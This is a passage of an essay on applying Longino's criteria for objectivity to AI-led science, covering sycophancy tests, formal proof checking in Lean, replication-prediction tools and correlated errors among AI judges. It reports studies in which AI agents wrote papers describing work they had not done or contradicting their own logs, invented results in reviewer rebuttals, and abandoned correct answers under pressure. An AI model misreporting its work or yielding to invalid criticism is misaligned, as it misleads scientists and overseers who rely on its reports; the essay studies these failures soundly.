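System B distinguishes correct from incorrect criticism much better than system A does. Given 100 criticisms of each kind, A revises 170 times, almost regardless of whether the critic is right, while B revises only 65 times. Counting revisions alone would therefore make A seem more open to criticism. Chance could easily shift the gap between either system's revision rates for correct and incorrect criticism by about ten percentage points, so A may hardly distinguish between them at all.

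B still ignores 40 valid criticisms, four times as many as A, and this could matter more in a field whose critics are usually right. If 180 of the 200 criticisms were valid and the rates stayed the same, A would respond wrongly to 34 of them and B to 73. If both kinds of mistake count equally, A makes fewer mistakes than B whenever more than about 71 per cent of the criticisms are valid. However, a system that agreed with every critic would make only 20 mistakes in that field, fewer than either A or B, and would show no uptake. The difference between the two rates therefore measures uptake better, though the number of mistakes matters when choosing which system to use.

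Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, calculated the same difference for ten models, most of them older or small. They suggested the right answer when a model had been wrong and a wrong answer when it had been right. These five models, with figures in per cent, show how varied the results were:

| Model | Corrected a wrong answer | Abandoned a right answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
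| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 8.3 | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6 | 3.9 | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.8 | 49.9 | −14.1 |

Nee and colleagues suggested both correct and incorrect changes to the models' answers. SmolLM3-3B accepted all of them, so its uptake would have looked perfect if the suggestions had all been correct. GPT-4o mini was the hardest of the five models to mislead, but it ignored most of the correct suggestions. Even GPT-4o's high score doesn't show that it responds to reasons, because the suggestions came without arguments and it may have just recognised the right answers.

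A test for science should therefore use criticisms that give reasons, and the valid and invalid ones should be alike in every other way. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal et al., 2026) found that models followed an objection 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when it named a particular alternative answer. If the valid criticisms in a test named the correct answer and the invalid ones only expressed doubt, a system that agreed with any specific objection would appear to be good at telling them apart. For the same reason, the valid and invalid criticisms should match in confidence, length and the critic's apparent rank.

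The judge should also read the replies, because when B rejects an invalid criticism, it meets Longino's condition only if it gives a reason that the critic could answer. Otherwise, a system that rejected 95 invalid criticisms with the same polite sentence would score as well as one that refuted each of them.

The hardest part is deciding which criticisms are valid. Specialists can plant a known error, such as a wrong statistical test in the liver analysis, and write one criticism that identifies it and another that objects to a correct step. This doesn't work for assumptions that the whole field shares, because the specialists would label a challenge to one of them invalid, and a system that took the challenge seriously would lose points. Some of the labelers should therefore come from outside the field. When these outsiders and the specialists disagree about a criticism, the judge should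 set it aside and report the results for it separately.

### The next version of a model

An agent's concession usually lasts only until the conversation ends. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need a lasting record of their beliefs that they can revise as an investigation proceeds. Such a record could carry a correction from one session to the next, but the underlying model would stay the same until its owner retrained it.

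Retraining can change how a model responds to criticism in general, not only whether it repeats a particular mistake. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, largely kept their stated answers when a user objected. Every version that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, sometimes dropped its answer. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This suggests that developers introduce much of the problem during post-training and could reduce it.

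Training a model to stick to its answers, the obvious remedy for sycophancy, can also make it worse at correcting its errors. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this kind of training on four small open models. On a set of fact-checking questions, it mostly made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The model abandoned correct answers less often, by 32.9 points, but it also corrected wrong answers less often when given real evidence, by 48.9 points when the evidence came from the user and 53.7 points when it came as a reference note.

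When Ma and colleagues trained the same model to resist pressure and to accept evidence, it improved at both on these questions. But across all four models and four sets of questions, the combined training failed to improve both abilities in seven of the 16 cases. *ReCrit* (2026) presents a training method with a similar aim for scientific questions. In one of its examples, a model gives the wrong number of carbon signals for a cube-shaped molecule. When the user asks it to verify the answer, it works through the molecule's symmetry again and finds that it had treated different carbon atoms as equivalent. This gives a chemist an argument to check rather than just an apology.

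A judge should therefore test both the old version and the new one with valid and invalid criticisms. If the next version of system B revised after 30 valid criticisms and no invalid ones, its owner could truthfully advertise that it no longer gives in to mistaken critics, even though the difference between its revisions after valid and invalid criticisms would have fallen from 55 points to 30. For a specific fault, such as the classifier's confusion about harmless tissue, the judge should also test the new version on slides that the pathologist never reported, since a company could correct her examples without fixing the cause.

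Bisht and colleagues point out that journals mostly publish successful conclusions, so a model trained on them gets few examples of how researchers came to abandon a hypothesis. They cite a 2016 study that trained a machine learning model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model then predicted successful conditions better than experienced chemists did. If agents and laboratories kept similar records of refuted hypotheses, the next model could learn from the refutations as well as from the claims that survived.

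### The published record

When an AI system changes its claims for good reasons during an investigation, other scientists benefit only if the paper reflects the change. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each write 15 papers following up existing research, mostly from US national laboratories. The scientists behind that research proposed the new directions and set the conditions a successful paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done, didn't match their own code, or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs.

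The agents had received the rules in advance, and the researchers restarted each agent up to five times to review and improve its paper. Lee and colleagues found that the agents checked their work too leniently and too rarely went back to change their approach. In such cases the agent's own files already contained the evidence against a claim, but it had no effect on the paper.

Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, which is a reason for some caution about its own score. Even so, the results suggest that better models can reduce false reporting, and that comparing a paper with its logs is a practical way to find it.

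Replies to reviewers need the same comparison. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) warns that models trained to write such replies directly often invent experimental results. A reviewer of the liver paper might ask for a new analysis without the doubtful slides, and receive a letter saying that the authors have done it and the conclusion still holds. If the agent invented the analysis, the record would show uptake that never took place. *Paper2Rebuttal* proposes that the system break the review into separate concerns, gather evidence for each and let a person check the plan before it drafts anything. A journal could also require every new result in a reply to link to the code and output that produced it.

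After publication, uptake can mean a correction, a withdrawal (as when OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts in October 2026) or a reasoned defence. A judge can sample serious criticisms and record whether each led to one of these responses, how long it took, and whether the critic answered any defence. It also matters whether later papers that relied on the claim reflect the criticism. If the professor corrects the liver paper but five other groups keep using the old scores, the correction has reached only part of the community.

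Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry in which AI systems would record every hypothesis before testing it. This would expose some failures that readers can't see in finished papers, such as an agent testing 40 hypotheses and reporting only the one that succeeded. For the registry to help with uptake, each entry would also need to include what result would count against the hypothesis and why the agent later kept or dropped it. Otherwise readers could see that an agent had dropped a hypothesis, but not whether it had a good reason.

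## Shared public standards: formal proof, benchmarks and automated evaluation

Whether an agent had a good reason to drop a hypothesis depends on what its field counts as a good reason. Longino's third condition therefore requires public standards that bind everyone who takes part and that people can criticise.

On the first half, Longino wrote in 1996 that anyone who professes a standard allows others to judge them by it, and can't decide in private that they have met it. If the company behind the liver classifier calls it "clinically validated", liver specialists can hold the classifier to the tests they apply to one another's methods. The second half concerns criticism of the standards themselves. If liver specialists all grade scarring on the same four-step scale, a critic could argue that the scale predicts liver failure badly. This assumes that the field wants to predict liver failure.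 In Longino's view, anyone who relies on a standard presupposes that it has survived criticism of this kind.

AI-led science produces more papers than people can judge one at a time, so it is tempting to let a program apply the standards. This works best in mathematics, where a program can almost fully apply one of the most important standards.

### What a checked proof establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. Its kernel, which does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. It applies the same test to a famous professor, a student and an AI system, so it meets the first half of the condition better than a human referee could.

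Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes what formal verification can add to ordinary refereeing. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. The result was formally verified in November 2026. The AI company Axiom Math also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor, correctable errors that the journals had missed in 47 published papers.

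Critics and authors can both use Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that he thinks any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. Very large proofs are harder to check independently. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but a critic who relies on the author's computer can check the proof only while the author provides access.

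Buzzard's post, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists all four:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

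Software can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, but the first requires someone who understands the mathematics. Artificial Wasteland, a small website, applied the questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on its pages were stronger than what the files proved.

### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. The statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because it is grammatical, but would reject any attempted proof.

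The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a slip in the definitions required *a* to be both even and odd, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The definitions are therefore like Longino's background assumptions, in that Lean's kernel checks what follows from them but people have to ask whether the definitions are the right ones.

This can take a lot of reading, since the statement of the classification theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving a real group off the list, which would make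 the theorem false and so unprovable. But it is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why readers have to check what the Lean code states. According to the Xena Project, 290 of the theorems in the release came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

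### Whether the written argument is right

A theorem can be correctly formalized and have a valid formal proof even if the written proof is unsound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks. In the easier one, someone has already translated a theorem's statement correctly, and an AI system has to turn the written proof into one that Lean accepts. The harder task is to translate a whole text faithfully, including each step of its argument. A system can succeed at the easier task by changing or replacing a faulty step in the written proof.

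In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues use this proof as their main example and argue that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true, because the Lean proof establishes it. But an expert on fluids who wants to use a step from the written paper can't rely on the Lean check and has to find that step in the Lean code.

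Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it in every case. The proof concerns all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often AI mistranslates ordinary papers. Their examples of actual mistranslations are more useful to a judge.

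### Whether the checker is right

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a serious one. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", which was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel. It passed both checks because of two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the Lean bug, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

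In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) argued more broadly that Lean's design puts too much into the kernel, and that storing proofs for a second program to recheck is a burden with little benefit. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error of this kind that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replied in effect that a second kernel still helps, because anyone trying to fool both has to find two different bugs.

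*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. The proof answers Paulson better than adding more kernels would, because it rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself and doesn't depend on two programs having different mistakes. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. Lean's developers were therefore doing what Longino describes, testing one standard while holding others fixed. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

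### Whether anyone can use the result

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof is valid, whether the theorem is trivial or important. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue that checked code has little value if nobody uses it. Early in 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a result on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already working on. The company's code was correct, but the other team found that tidying it up was more trouble than starting again.

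Avigad and colleagues accept that the Navier–Stokes solution is almost certainly right, but call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They don't think this is inevitable. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane, and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. The kernel applies the same test in all these cases, so mathematicians need further standards to tell them apart, such as whether a reader can follow the argument and use its ideas elsewhere.

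### A tool that predicts replication

Most fields have nothing like a kernel, so developers build tools that score research. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (2026), the philosopher Carole Lee applies Longino's conditions directly to these tools. Her main example is a set of models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020 to predict whether a study will replicate, which roughly means that repeating it with new data will give the same result.

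The developers trained the models on 96 psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration, a large replication project, had repeated. One model used each paper's text, one its reported statistics, and one both. The models were 65 to 78 per cent accurate on 317 other studies in psychology and economics. In pooled data from other projects, prediction markets, where people bet on replication outcomes, were 52 per cent accurate, and surveys were 48 per cent accurate.

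To train and test such a model, someone has to decide which studies replicated. The Open Science Collaboration reported several answers:

| What counts as a successful replication | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The new result is statistically significant in the same direction as the original | 36% |
| The team that repeated the study judges that it replicated | 39% |
| The original effect size lies within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
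| The original and new data combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

Yang and colleagues used the second definition. Lee finds that the teams nearly always judged by the first, so the tool mostly predicts whether a repeat of the study would produce another significant result.

That is worth knowing, but it is different from how much confidence a claim deserves. Suppose a study of 400 people finds an effect with a p-value of 0.012, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Another team repeats it with 100 people and finds an effect of the same size. Because the sample is smaller, the p-value is about 0.21, so the replication fails by the first definition. But combining the data gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the "failed" replication has strengthened the evidence. Lee mentions several studies of tamoxifen that found no significant effect on survival from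 breast cancer, although their combined data showed one.

The choice of definition also limits how accurate the tool can be for other purposes. The second and fourth definitions gave success rates of 39 and 68 per cent, so they must have disagreed about at least about 29 per cent of the studies. A model that predicted the teams' judgments perfectly would therefore have been at most about 71 per cent accurate at predicting what the combined evidence showed.

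### Inference by false ascent

Lee calls the mistake behind such misuse "inference by false ascent", a term from earlier work by Nancy Cartwright, Julian Reiss and others. People design a measure for one concrete purpose, then describe it more abstractly. Because the abstract description also covers other purposes, they use the measure for those without checking that it works. The journal impact factor, for instance, began as a way to help librarians choose which journals to buy. People then redescribed it as a measure of "scientific impact" and used it to judge individual articles and authors.

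In the replication case, a prediction of the teams' judgments was treated as a prediction of "replicability", and Yang and colleagues then proposed using it to improve confidence in findings. A reliabilist who asks only how often the model is right could miss the problem, because the model is accurate under the original definition.

Lee gives three reasons to expect the same mistake with other AI tools. First, people disagree about what terms such as rigour and replicability mean. Second, a tool that produces a score is easy to reuse for other purposes. Third, models need a lot of data, so developers may choose whichever measure is available for the most studies. Yang and colleagues chose team judgments partly because replication studies commonly reported them, and this choice yielded a dataset of 413 studies. Other researchers still thought the dataset was so small that it might have inflated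 the accuracy figures.

Using a measure for a second purpose is sometimes reasonable. Lee imagines replication teams arguing that their definition also works for judging how much confidence a claim deserves. The teams say that journals prefer significant results, so the original data are probably biased, and combining them with new data would bring the bias back. Their opponents can accept all of this evidence and still prefer to combine the data. The evidence again underdetermines the choice, and Lee turns to Longino's four conditions because more data of the same kind wouldn't settle the dispute.

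Under her proposed norm, Critically Engaged Pragmatism, scientific communities should "vigorously scrutinize the purposes and purpose-specific reliability" of these tools. "Pragmatism" here means judging a tool by how well it serves a particular purpose. Economists already do this with price indexes, without having to decide which one measures the "real" price level. An index that accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods is better for adjusting pensions, while one that tracks a fixed basket of goods may be better for estimating basic living costs.

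Under this norm, a journal that wanted to select papers using a replicability score would have to test the score for that purpose and answer authors who criticized the test. This is demanding because each new use needs its own data, and replication data are scarce. Lee also admits that criticism may not resolve every dispute. But the norm would prevent the most common shortcut, which is to cite a score's accuracy in one use as support for another.

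The argument applies to newer systems too. King and Worthington found that Claude wrote better comments on drafts than paid experts did. A conference that cited this result as a reason to let Claude decide which papers to accept would make an inference by false ascent. A journalist who took "checked in Lean" to mean that every sentence of a paper is correct would make the same mistake.

### Who decides what the standards are for

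If a tool is good only for a particular purpose, someone has to choose that purpose. Lee contrasts two views on who should choose, neither of which leaves the decision to whoever built the tool. Reiss would let the wider public decide what measures such as price indexes are for, since governments base policy on them. Longino would have scientific communities debate their own goals.

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its central claim is that AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark is "detrimental to the science of mathematics" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for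 the real goal of understanding.

They argue that famous problems became famous because solving one was a good sign of progress in understanding. The solver had usually found new ideas on the way, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. A solution is a worse sign if a company can produce a long proof without new ideas that people can use. Friends of the signatory Stanislav Smirnov had compared mathematicians to labourers complaining about an excavator. In an interview in 中国新闻周刊's *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), he replies that the excavator is at an archaeological site, where it digs faster than people but may destroy what they are looking for.

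Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends the companies' work in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example when computers began to help with proofs. He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, so formally verified machine proofs give them more to build on. He adds that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is also a discovery. He compares the change to satellite navigation, which he says nobody regrets for making it trivial to find one's longitude.

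The comparison with navigation doesn't answer the objection. A sailor wants to know the ship's position and doesn't care how the device finds it, but the signatories say mathematicians mainly want what they learn on the way to an answer. Nguyen's point about undigested theorems is better, because it shows that mathematics can progress even when nobody understands everything it depends on.

Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, disagreed for another reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he shares much of the signatories' concern but denies that mathematicians have a single primary goal. Some want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse. He thinks it has been good for the field to have both, and doesn't want to tell the first group that their temperament is wrong. Longino's condition requires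 standards to be open to this kind of criticism. Cornelißen reports that the declaration came out of a week of discussion among its signatories, and that one of them, Terence Tao, conceded there had been no time for wider consultation. More than 7,200 people had signed it within five days, but the amount of support doesn't address Gowers's objection.

His objection does not undermine all of the declaration. According to 机器之心's *突发！陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合声明* (2026), the declaration also criticises companies for announcing results before anyone has written a proper paper, extracted the new methods or cited earlier work. Mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems expect these things of one another too. M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears beside Nguyen's, says it was naive to expect corporations to follow academic norms. On Longino's view, though, a company that announces a proof to mathematicians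 is claiming to share their standards, so mathematicians can hold the company to those standards. It is harder to answer Doğan's other criticism, that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers and so are badly placed to blame a machine for producing them efficiently.

### Two disputes over mathematical benchmarks

The Navier–Stokes problem became a public test long before AI companies used it, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to it and six other problems in 2000. According to 机器之心, a dispute began as soon as OpenAI announced its proof. The proof concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, and critics said the standard question is about a fluid with no such force. OpenAI replied that it had proved statements C and D of the official problem, though it did not claim the prize.

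The official description asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that smooth solutions always exist without an outside force, while statements C and D allow such a force and say that solutions can break down. OpenAI was therefore right about the wording. Critics can still argue that the description should not have allowed the force, because the unforced problem is harder or more interesting. Anyone can assess that criticism of the benchmark's design, because the institute published the wording about 25 years before OpenAI's result.

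OpenAI's October release is harder for outsiders to judge as a test. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and announced results on 372 (9 per cent). It counted 63 per cent of those as fully solved, which is about 6 per cent of the original 4,000. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45 per cent. A different selection of problems or a different definition of success could explain the gap. Leech and colleagues also found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI used. Mathematicians can check each proof, but they can't tell how much the prompts contributed to the success rate.

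### Signs that a standard is closed to challenge

A standard may go unchallenged for years simply because it is good, so a lack of criticism isn't enough to show that it has stopped being open. These signs are more telling:

- People quote a score without being able to say what it measures or which use anyone has tested it for.
- Defenders answer objections to the standard by citing the standard. If someone doubts that a formal statement matches the theorem, it doesn't help to reply that the code compiles.
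- Critics can't get the questions, the right answers or the model. Lee notes that researchers who built a reviewing tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o could rewrite its prompts but couldn't change the model underneath.
- Someone has demonstrated a fault, and those in charge have neither changed the standard nor explained why they kept it.
- The people who know the standard best would lose money or status if it changed.

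A judge can also ask what change a critic last brought about, and when. Lean's developers can point to the bug that Gopinathan reported on 28 July 2026. If the owner of a replicability score can't name one, the judge could submit a well-supported objection, such as one about the difference between the 39 and 68 per cent definitions, and see whether anyone answers it.

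## Tempered equality when AI systems outperform specialists

A well-supported objection may go unanswered because of who makes it. Longino's fourth condition, tempered equality, lets a community give some critics more authority than others because of their training and record, but not because of their money or power. In AI-led science, an AI system may be the critic with the best record.

Longino added the word "tempered" in 2002 to allow for differences in intellectual capacity. Hicks sees some tension between this and Longino's 1990 version, which was meant to disqualify communities where assumptions dominate because their supporters have political power. The two versions are compatible if a community must hear critics regardless of their power but may give more weight to criticism from those with greater ability. On that reading, criticism from an AI system that outperforms specialists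 in fair tests should also get extra weight, whether or not the system counts as a member of the community.

### The weight that a better record earns

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in independent tests the liver classifier correctly judges whether a slide shows scarring 95 per cent of the time, and the pathologist 88 per cent. If they disagree about a slide and nobody has anything to add, the professor should side with the classifier.

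But the professor shouldn't ignore her. If her mistakes and the classifier's are independent, the classifier alone is right on 11.4 per cent of slides (0.95 × 0.12) and she alone is right on 4.4 per cent (0.88 × 0.05), so she is right in 28 per cent of their disagreements. If they tended to make the same mistakes, so that both were wrong on 4 per cent of slides instead of 0.6 per cent, she would be right in only 11 per cent of disagreements. A specialist with a worse record can still catch many of a system's errors if she doesn't share them.

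These figures apply only when the professor has just the two verdicts to judge by. The pathologist has also found that the classifier mistakes one harmless kind of tissue for scarring, and the professor can check this by looking at the slides. The classifier's 95 per cent record doesn't refute her criticism, because a system with that record could easily have this fault.

Some objections have nothing to do with performance. A patient might complain that the trial measured scarring when people with liver disease mostly want to avoid liver failure. The patient can make this point without a track record of grading slides, and it would hold even if the classifier graded every slide perfectly.

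A community may also give an AI system more authority than its record supports, for example by deferring to the classifier because its members assume that software can't be prejudiced. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists believe that AI tools have no standpoint or can represent every standpoint, when the tools actually carry the standpoints of their developers and training data. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that they saw as objective, or where human bias seemed undesirable, which is how most scientists would describe their own work.

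### Counting independent reviewers

If one AI reviewer deserves a lot of weight, ten who agree might seem to deserve ten times as much. This would be roughly right if their errors were independent. Suppose *n* reviewers score a paper, and each score equals the paper's true quality plus an error with variance σ². The average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/*n*, so adding reviewers makes the average steadily more accurate. But if the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The panel is then only as accurate as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

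effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. It gives these results for reviewers:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Ten reviewers count as | A thousand count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
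| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors (ρ) is 0.6, going from 10 reviewers to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about a tenth of one independent reviewer. A group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent reviewers, or about 1.7 in this case, so exceeding that limit requires reviewers whose errors are less correlated.

The formula assumes that all reviewers' errors have the same variance and that every pair is equally correlated. Real panels only approximate this. An average correlation can hide a reviewer whose errors are quite unlike everyone else's and who is therefore worth more than the formula suggests.

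A more serious limitation is that correlation measures only how errors vary together from one paper to the next. Suppose a panel reviews only hormone studies, and every reviewer overrates all of them by the same amount because they all assume that hormones regulate behaviour. This shared mistake would affect ρ only if the panel also reviewed papers that don't depend on the assumption. A panel could therefore have a low correlation and still share the kind of assumption that worries Longino most.

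### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, when random choice would have produced 33 per cent. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some agreement is unsurprising, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. But pairs of more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may therefore make a panel less varied.

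This also matters when people use one AI system to establish another's record. Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a marker accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers differed. A system's authority therefore has to rest on tests with independently established answers.

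Agreement on wrong answers doesn't show how often two models fail together. Suppose each model gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong, but only one of those questions is the same for both, and they give the same wrong answer to it. By the measure above, their agreement is 100 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that avoids this problem by counting every case in which at least one model is wrong. Here it would give 1 out of 19, or about 5 per cent.

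*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of the effective-number formula on AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. A second method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

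All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model, and on three other datasets the best model beat the majority.

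Kohli found no easy remedy. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would have counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, but that estimate is for people drawn at random from a crowd. Ten liver specialists who trained in the same hospitals might count as fewer.

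The correlation varies a lot with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical human crowds. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts counted as 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new prompt added less independence than a new family did. The panel still outperformed each of its members. A panel can therefore be useful even if it has far fewer independent judges than members, especially when nobody knows in advance which member is best.

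None of these tasks is much like finding a flaw in a research paper, and some of the models are now old. A judge can measure the correlation in a particular field directly by planting 100 errors in papers and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 20, and their misses are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 16 in common, the correlation is 0.75, and ten such reviewers would count as 1.3 independent ones.

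### Votes and objections

We can use the effective number to judge how much to trust a panel's combined verdict, but not to decide whether to listen to a member who disagrees. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates the difference with 15 models that answered legal questions. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The best model scored 90.5 per cent and the majority vote only 84.3 per cent, so adding the weaker models' votes made the result worse.

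The best model got 9.5 per cent of the questions wrong, but all the models failed together on only 1.6 per cent. So in about five-sixths of the cases where the best model failed, some weaker model had the right answer. A few of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. Counting votes can't separate them from the rest, but asking the dissenting model for the relevant statute might, because a lawyer could look it up.

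This suggests that, under tempered equality, the votes of weaker models and less accurate specialists may deserve little weight, but their objections should be considered when they come with a reason that somebody can check. A community with too few human reviewers can fairly require such a reason before it spends time on an objection, but it shouldn't dismiss the objection just because a stronger model disagrees.

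A scientific community may also have reason to keep working on ideas that the best judge rejects. *Tensions Among Ideals* (Rolin 2021) discusses Kitcher's argument that some scientists should pursue a theory even when everyone rationally agrees that a rival is better. Nobody can be sure which theory will turn out to be true, so the community does better by spreading its efforts. Kitcher thought personal ambition would help, because a scientist who pursues an unpopular theory gets great credit if it succeeds. Miriam Solomon doubts that efforts will spread out by themselves and wants funders to make sure they do.

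Her concern applies more strongly to AI agents. A thousand copies of one model have no separate careers to risk on a less favored hypothesis, and if they all rank the same hypothesis first, they may all work on it. Someone would have to assign some of the copies, or another model, to the second-ranked hypothesis.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

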